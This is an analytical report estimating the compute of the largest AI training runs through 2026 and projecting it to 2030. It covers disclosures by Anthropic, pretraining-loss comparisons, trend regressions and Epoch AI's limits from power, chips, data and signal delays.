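McCandlish's statement, as quoted in the thread by Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about the size of training runs, covers "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. "Most" allows exceptions, which McCandlish did not name. "Released" excludes models that Anthropic used only internally, and might or might not include a system offered to a few selected partners. The statement also doesn't cover other companies, whose training data Anthropic says it cannot see.

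The most likely exceptions are Anthropic's largest models, which matter most for this estimate. In 2026 these were the Mythos and Fable lines. Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with both lines, and probably Opus 5.5, being above 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks several of the Opus 4 models are below that level. The disclosure therefore gives an upper limit for the typical Claude model of 2026, but not for Anthropic's largest run.

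McCandlish's claim is unaudited, and it supported Anthropic's position on regulation. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and McCandlish was arguing that this threshold misses some capable models. Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June. The claim also makes Anthropic look good, because it implies that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. On the other hand, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside, and the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

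If the claim is accurate, many outsiders had guessed too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he cut this to about 25,000 H100s and assumed 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers, which halves the number of operations the same chips can do. His original figure was at least three times too high for any Opus 4 model that McCandlish's statement covers.

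Part of the difference could come from what Anthropic counts. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the outputs of a Mythos model. Anthropic could reasonably leave Mythos's training out of the total for Opus 4.8, but a low total for the smaller model would then depend on a much larger run that it excludes.

The disclosure also limits what anyone can assume about the missing entries in Costa's audit. A missing entry does not imply a small run, but extending the old trend to fill the gaps would have put Claude models well above Grok 4, when most of the 2026 releases apparently used a fifth of Grok 4's compute or less. Some of those releases still advanced the state of the art, so the most capable model can come from a much smaller run than the largest one.

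### What pretraining loss reveals

Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own loss figures in November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

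OpenAI measured its models on its internal code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The later figures in the table are from IT之家's report on Kaplan's article, which compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
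| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different capability scores. The natural explanation is that OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model, or very similar ones, and that reinforcement learning produced the difference in scores. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly equal loss while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Loss can therefore help an outsider recognise when a new release is not a new pretraining run, but it can't be used to estimate how much compute went into reinforcement learning, because that stage leaves pretraining loss unchanged.

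The figures also support Epoch AI's conclusion about GPT-5. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, then rapid improvement starting at GPT-5.3, with a loss similar to GPT-4.5's only by GPT-5.5. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI put off larger pretraining runs until 2026. But the measurement may be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each one harder to predict, so a better model can have the same loss as an older one. OpenAI also had little unseen text to test on.

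Getting from loss to an amount of compute is harder. While the training method stays the same, loss tends to fall with compute along a curve such as

L = E + A / C^α

where E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and A and α depend on the data and the method. If a second model has a lower loss, the ratio of its compute to that of the first is

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

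On OpenAI's metric, GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.876. If the floor E is 0 and α is 0.05, GPT-4.5 needed 1.9 times as much compute as GPT-4o. If E is 0.6, it needed 6.9 times as much with the same α, or 2.6 times as much with α = 0.1. Researchers inside a company can estimate E and α from many small runs, but outsiders have no such runs. Even OpenAI lists the unknown value of E among the weaknesses of its metric.

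Training methods also improve, which lowers the loss at a given amount of compute, so a falling loss can come from larger runs, better methods or both. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating the two. Its pretraining runs therefore probably grew that year, but by an unknown amount.

Comparing losses between companies is even less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, and Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the same test data and Microsoft already used the same tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, but the two models could still have used quite different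 amounts of compute to reach those scores.

### Ceilings from chips and money

A developer's total stock of chips limits how large an undisclosed run can be. Outsiders can estimate that stock from power capacity, spending and satellite images of data centres.

Epoch AI tentatively estimated how much computing capacity developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimated that Anthropic had at least a million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google as a whole had about 4 million in operation, and DeepMind probably used slightly under half of them. The table shows how much computation those stocks could do in 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed.

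| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | All chips for 90 days | A quarter of the chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 3 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The third column is close to a hard limit for a run of that length. The last column is a more realistic limit, since companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments. It assumes that a quarter of the chips go to the training run, but a company determined to set a record could commit more. Training for six months would double the figures, as would using 8-bit arithmetic if it reached the same utilization.

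Spreading a training run over several sites makes it less efficient, because its chips constantly exchange results. This lowers the upper limit on the size of the largest run. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The whole site could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

Spending provides a rough check. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. If it had about a million H100-equivalents on average that year, it paid a little under $2 per chip-hour, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost about $1.3 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A tenth of that would buy almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the same price, so OpenAI could have afforded a run at least as large as Grok 4's that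 year.

Outsiders have used the same reasoning to guess the training compute of particular models. A calculation in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* finds that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilization would do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and suggests about 10²⁷ for both Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud. The calculation assumes 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would do about 6 × 10²⁶, barely more than Grok 4. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov used an even lower figure for Fable 5.0, 3 × 10²⁶, which would leave Grok 4 as the largest run.

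Some people also inferred a larger run from how much better Mythos was than earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, says Anthropic had probably scaled up its training compute. Anthropic credited the jump to human research and kept the details secret. It later said that it had reached the frontier with several models below 10²⁶ FLOP, so a jump in ability is weaker evidence of a larger run than it seemed.

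As of early December 2026, no later model has been shown to have used more training compute than Grok 4, though one may well have. A reasonable range for the largest completed run is 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower end is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the upper end is about what the largest known site could do in three months. The true figure could be higher if a company trained for longer, used 8-bit numbers or linked several sites. OpenAI's stock of chips was also on course to grow about fourfold during the year.

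Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Nesov guesses that this run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Before the disclosure, he expected four times as much, but he was then counting 8-bit operations.

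## Fitting the growth trend

Both routes need the factor g by which the largest training run grows each year. Two models are enough to estimate g roughly. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 1,700 times as much training compute as GPT-3, from May 2020, so compute grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. But a threefold error in either model's compute would change that rate by about a quarter, and a different pair of models would give a different rate. Researchers therefore fit a line to many models.

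### From a list of models to a growth rate

The researcher chooses a set of models and records each one's release date t, in years, and training compute C. On an ordinary graph, the points would lie almost flat for years and then shoot upward, and the last few models would determine the position of any straight line. Taking the logarithm of compute solves this, because every tenfold increase then takes up the same distance on the graph. The line is

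log₁₀ C = a + b × t

The usual method, least squares, picks the values of a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible in total. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains each year, and it converts to the more familiar figures as follows:

g = 10ᵇ

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / b ≈ 3.6 / b

A slope of 0.6 means fourfold growth a year and a doubling time of six months. A slope of 0.7 means fivefold growth a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

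Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much the slope depends on which models are in the list. They draw models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until they have a new list of the same length, and then fit the line again. After 500 or 1,000 rounds, the middle 90% of the slopes gives a 90% interval. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 in every round, to allow for errors in the estimates. Random errors like these mostly cancel out over a long list, but consistent errors, such as underestimating the compute of recent models, would not.

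The fitted line runs through the middle of the chosen models, so the largest model each year usually lies above it. A forecast of the largest future run can take its growth rate from the line but should start from the largest existing run.

### Choices that change the rate

In 2024, Epoch AI ran many versions of this analysis on its database, which had compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if it has a highly cited paper, a record score on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or many users. The results varied a good deal.

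| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| All notable models | from February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Top ten at release | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo models | from 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Top ten, with them | from 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
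| Top ten language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

**Record-setters or the top ten.** Epoch AI fits the trend to every model that was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. Fitting only the models that set a new compute record would be the most direct approach, but there are so few that one unusually large project can tilt the line. Sevilla and colleagues had only 26 from 1952 to 2022, and advised against relying on them. The exact cutoff matters little, since anything from the top five to the top twenty gives compute growth of between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year from 2010.

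A later start year makes the fitted growth rate more relevant to the present but leaves less data. Fitting only the two years after February 2022 gave an interval wide enough to include both growth barely faster than Moore's law and growth faster than any on record. Starting in 2010 gives a narrow interval but averages over a change in the trend. When Epoch let the trend line for the top ten bend, the bent line fitted better than a straight one in every bootstrap sample and showed slower growth from about 2018.

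**Language models or all models.** Language models started small and caught up with the largest game-playing and image systems around 2020. Their training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year, but that rate includes the catching up, which could happen only once. Anyone who had extrapolated it would have predicted far too much compute. The rate for the largest language models since 2020 is a better guide, because by then they were the largest models of any kind.

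**Outliers.** AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were Go-playing systems that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2017. They used far more compute than other models of the time, mostly to simulate games for training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Excluding them raises the recent growth rate from 3.3 to 4.2 times per year, and also letting the trend line jump at the break raises it to 4.8. Over five and a half years, growth at 4.8 rather than 3.3 times per year leads to almost eight times as much compute.

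**Missing recent models.** A regression includes only models with a compute estimate, which excludes most of the closed models in Costa's sample. If a large closed model has no estimate, a smaller documented model takes its place in the top five or ten, which makes the line too flat at the end.

The size of the problem depends on what developers trained in 2026. If Grok 4 was still the largest run in December of that year, the record had grown by a factor of only 3.1 a year since GPT-3. The factor rises to 3.9 if a company had secretly completed a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both rates are lower than most fits that end in 2024 or 2025 give.

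### Published rates since 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold growth a year. Its data ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, which took over 300,000 times as much compute. An addendum found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, close to the rate at which Moore's law says the number of transistors on a chip doubles.

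Training compute soon grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend predicted. By OpenAI's figures, AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from October 2017, the largest run would have reached about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 4,000 times less.

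The calculation was sound for the years it covered. Sevilla and colleagues repeated it with about twice as many models and got a doubling time of 3.7 months for almost the same period. But much of the growth came from developers starting to use chips they could already have bought. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips. Four years later, Google trained a model called NASv3 on 800, a 400-fold increase. In 2024, eight years after NASv3, Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 chips, only about 20 times as many, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*.

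Epoch AI offers a similar explanation, with low confidence. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, and developers could expand them quickly once they saw that scaling up worked. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Other possible causes include the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets and the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of chips.

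Rising costs would have ended the 2018 trend before long anyway. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. It concluded that absolute limits were far away. But if compute grows tenfold a year, the cost of a cluster rises from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years, or about six if chips keep getting cheaper. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing that fast would quickly become unaffordable.

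The next major estimate was much lower. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and divided their history into three eras. Training compute doubled every 21 months up to 2010, and roughly every six months after that, as deep learning spread. From late 2015, a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo, used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for this group doubled only about every ten months, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year.

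The third era was the least certain. The researchers had picked out its models by eye and only afterwards found a numerical threshold that selected them. They acknowledged that the data also fitted a single trend that had slowed down. The choice between a separate era and a single trend mattered for forecasting the largest run, because the relevant models were the large ones, which had the slow growth rate. Extending that rate from 8 × 10²³ FLOP, the end of their line in early 2022, gives about 2 × 10²⁴ by the release of GPT-4, which is ten times too low. OpenAI's rate gave a figure that was much too high for the same date.

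In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year, and tested this rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. Fourfold growth gave about 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth gave 3 × 10²⁵. The true value was between the two. The test was partly circular, because the data used to estimate the rate included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the top ten. Those rates would have predicted between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a ninefold range after less than three years. That range included the true figure, which neither earlier trend's forecast did.

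The current figure is slightly higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, based on models in the top five. Epoch's September summary of findings gives the same rate, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Despite the page's recent date, the estimate may include little data from 2026, because compute figures for the largest closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

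Compute spending and capacity provide some evidence for the later period. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The companies were therefore still acquiring compute at close to the old rate, but their largest runs may not have grown as fast, since they could have used the additional chips for other work.

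### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

By the hardware formula, the growth of training compute is the product of the growth in the number of chips, the length of runs, chip speed and utilization. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each factor from 63 models that were released in 2018 or later and were in the top ten at the time. It excluded models finetuned from an existing one.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the three |
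|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The shares are based on the logarithms of the factors. The three factors multiply to 3.6, while the direct estimate for the same group of models is 4.17. Most of the difference arises because developers disclose different details for different models, so each factor is estimated from a different subset of them. For models where all three are known, the combined growth is 4.27. Epoch left out utilization, which seems to have risen only slightly.

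These sources of growth have different prospects. Chip speed depends on the manufacturer and rises in steps with each new generation. The number of chips depends mostly on money. The length of a run is the easiest to increase in the short term, but a developer that trains for too long would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects the largest language models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

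The same growth can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in the compute that a dollar buys. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the measured growth of compute. By these estimates, higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the trend. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth across all notable models since 2010 to spending.

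### Extrapolating to the end of 2030

From July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, to the end of 2030 is five and a half years. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would grow by a factor of 5^5.5, or about 7,000. Starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that gives

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^5.5 ≈ 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the 90% interval. It also includes a starting point of 10²⁶, because the figure for Grok 4's compute is an outside estimate and some other estimates are lower.

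| Growth per year | From 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | From 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 5× | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 7.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 6× | 9.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.9 × 10³⁰ |

A starting point five times lower makes every result five times lower, which at fivefold annual growth is the same as a one-year delay. An error in the growth rate compounds. Fourfold and sixfold annual growth differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year, but by more than five after four years and by 9.3 by the end of 2030. For long forecasts, the growth rate therefore matters more than the exact size of Grok 4.

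The projection also depends on the starting date. Growth of 4 to 6 times a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run at 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but evidence on individual models and data centres supports only 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷. Either a company has kept a very large run secret or the largest run has fallen behind the trend. The same fivefold annual growth from the lower range in December 2026 gives 3.5 × 10²⁹ to 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030, compared with 3.5 × 10³⁰ when starting from Grok 4.

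Which start is better depends on why the record fell behind. If developers only postponed their next large runs, the record could jump back to the old line. If they have found better uses for their chips, the record will probably stay below that line, and the later start is right. The table also assumes that somebody can build and pay for such runs, which we can't infer from the growth rate alone.

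### Slope errors and changes in the trend

The interval of 4 to 6 covers uncertainty about the slope of the fitted line. It doesn't cover everything that could happen to the next few years' growth. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) makes the distinction with a simple model, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The same model can describe training compute. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the average yearly change from m years of data, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

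K² × (τ²/m + τ)

The first term comes from error in the estimated growth rate and the second from future shocks. When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, τ equals m and the two terms are equal. This is roughly true here, since the data start in 2020 and the forecast runs to 2030. Uncertainty about the slope alone puts the 2030 figure within a factor of about 3 either way. Adding the equal term for future shocks widens this to a factor of nearly 5 either way, or from 7 × 10²⁹ to 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP. This correction is rough because Epoch's interval comes from a regression on individual models, not from yearly changes.

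Even the wider range assumes that the average growth rate stays the same. There is little reason to count on that, because growth sped up around 2010 and slowed around 2018. A bootstrap can't predict the next change because it only resamples existing models. In 2018 it would have produced an interval around tenfold growth, even though growth was about to fall by half or more.

Even a moderate slowdown would substantially lower the estimate for 2030. If runs stop getting longer in mid-2027 and developers don't compensate with more chips, growth falls from five times a year to about 3.6, and the 2030 figure falls from 3.5 × 10³⁰ to about 10³⁰ FLOP. If growth instead halves to 2.5 times a year at the start of 2028, the largest run at the end of 2030 is one eighth of the central figure, or about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is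 growing at that slower rate, and the largest run can't outgrow the supply of chips forever.

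## How far the trend can continue

If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. A developer would need the electricity, chips and data for a run of that size, and the money to pay for them. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI examined the physical limits and concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, about one seventeenth of the trend's projection.

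### Four physical limits

Epoch estimated how much of each input one developer could gather for a single training run by 2030, and how large a run that would allow. The fourth limit is the delay as signals pass between chips, and the scarce input there is time.

| Input | Amount for one run | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
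| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time, given signal delays | about nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Power would then have to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

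To see whether anyone could get 6 GW, Epoch started from the roughly 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have 8 GW.

Few single sites could supply so much, so the developer would probably have to connect several. Distance is a small obstacle. Data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would take about 0.11 seconds to synchronise, which allows 240 million model updates in 300 days. They would also need far more bandwidth than one current switch provides, but extra fibre costs little compared with the chips.

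Epoch expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year. Silicon wafers were plentiful, since the 2 million H100s projected for 2024 would take only about 5% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. In Epoch's median projection, one developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

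The data limit follows from the formula 6ND. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a developer gets the best model for its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter, so N is D/20 and the compute is 0.3 × D². The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which allows a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, and developers can train on the same material several times. Epoch left out AI-generated text, which it thought could remove the limit, though a given result might then take twice as much compute.

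Signal delays matter because a model's layers run one after another, and the model has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next. Extra chips can't shorten that sequence. Suppose each layer takes at least 400 microseconds per batch, Epoch's figure for a very large cluster, and the model has 1,000 layers. Each batch then takes at least 0.4 seconds, so nine months allow at most about 59 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on up to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, using about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size they speed up learning very little.

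Power therefore runs out first in Epoch's analysis, followed by chips. Going from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030 is a 400-fold increase in five and a half years:

400^(1/5.5) ≈ 3.0

Epoch's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP implies threefold growth a year from Grok 4. Epoch described it as a continuation of fourfold growth because its projection started from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024. Fourfold growth from there gives only 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 was about three times larger, so slower growth from it is enough to reach the same figure. If the largest run in December 2026 was still between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, reaching Epoch's figure would take growth of 3.2 to 4.5 times a year for four years.

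### The same inputs in 2026

AI data centres have grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its 2024 projection implied about 6.5 GW of AI capacity in North America by the end of 2025. At that point, OpenAI had 1.9 GW and Anthropic had 1.4 GW, according to an internal OpenAI memo for the Anthropic figure. Epoch estimates that the two companies had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute, which suggests a worldwide total of 16 to 22 GW. Even if only half of that was in North America, the projection was too low.

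OpenAI expects to have more than 10 GW of capacity in 2027. If it had 12 GW and gave a quarter to one training run, the run would get 3 GW, half of what Epoch's calculation requires. A run could get 6 GW by 2030 if OpenAI's capacity doubled after 2027 and the share stayed the same.

Chip production is near the top of the projected range. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Chips have become about 1.4 times faster each year, so the number sold must have grown by roughly 80% a year. Production can also jump quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The new chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

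The weakest input is the assumption that a developer can use 80% of its chips for training. Epoch reasoned that developers should spend about as much compute running a model as training it. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a company would be running last year's model while training a new one with four times the compute, so training would take 80% of its chips. But an estimated 44% of OpenAI's compute serves users, and experiments take up part of the rest, so a quarter is a more realistic share for one run.

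The data limit may also be tighter than Epoch thought. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the thread by backslashN, guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on about 60 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens of text are enough for only 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining, a third of the earlier figure. Using the text four times would raise this to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, if repeated text taught the model as much as new text. Reinforcement learning adds compute without needing more web text, so a shortage of text limits pretraining more than total training compute.

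### Why runs stop getting longer

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and they can't do so for much longer. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more time to train, but it commits the developer to older chips and older methods. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor q each year, a run of L years that ends on the fixed date has effective compute proportional to

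L × q^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln q. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Then q is about 4, and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A run that misses the best length loses little effective compute. With the same inputs, a four-month run gets 80% of the maximum and a twelve-month run gets 94%. A company that wants to release models often could therefore stop well before nine months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would fall to 5.7 months.

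Growing budgets don't have to shorten training runs, because developers can add new chips to a run that is already under way. They can also continue pretraining an existing model with better methods, which Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic now do. A model's total compute could then keep rising past nine months without committing the developer to the methods it started with.

If training runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year, yearly growth in compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold, or from fourfold to 2.9-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. If runs reach their maximum length in mid-2027, as Epoch expects, the largest run at the end of 2030 would need more than three times as many chips as it would if run length had kept growing.

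### One run's share of the world's chips

If the largest run grows fivefold a year while new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of capacity doubles each year. Grok 4's training used 15 million chip-days, only about 0.3% of what the world's AI chips could have done in a year at the time, so the share had plenty of room to grow.

By the end of 2030, the largest run would use about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity for the year. One company would have to own 40% of the world's AI chips and use half of them on a single run for nine months. A company that owned a fifth of the chips and used a quarter of them for six months would reach 2.5%. If 2.5% were the limit, fivefold growth could last about three years from Grok 4, until mid-2028. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as total capacity.

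Compute is already becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute kept growing this much faster than the world's total, their joint share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. It could not double again after that, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

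Capacity in 2030 is uncertain. The next table starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, with sales growing 2.5-fold in 2026 and at a range of rates after that. One run gets 5% of the total, as if a company with a fifth of the world's chips used a quarter of them. Power per unit of compute starts from OpenAI's 2025 figures and falls by a factor of 1.28 to 1.4 a year.

| Yearly growth in sales from 2027 | H100-equivalents sold by end of 2030 | Power for all of them | One run: 90 days, 16-bit | One run: 180 days, 8-bit |
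|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 460 million | 95–150 GW | 7 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 2× | 1.1 billion | 220–340 GW | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.5× | 2.2 billion | 450–700 GW | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last row needs about as much power as the United States generated on average in 2023 (477 GW). Epoch thought that adding more than about 100 GW for data centres would take unprecedented effort, though it considered only the United States. The first row is much more plausible, and it still allows a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the developer trains for several months with 8-bit numbers. The fivefold trend would need a 180-day run on about 280 million H100-equivalents, even at 8-bit speed. That is more than half the chips in the first row.

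Construction times make a late surge difficult. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a little over four months, but supplying power takes longer. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, while a connection to the American grid recently took five years on average and a new transmission line takes about ten. A developer that decides in 2027 to build gas turbines beside its data centre could have them running by 2029, while one that waits for a grid connection may get no power before 2032.

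### Money and competing uses

The cost of chips and power doesn't rule out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would cost about $260 billion at 2025 rental prices. If performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, that falls to about $36 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A run of 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $620 billion at the same 2030 prices. Prices may not fall so smoothly, since demand pushed the hourly price of AI chips up by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

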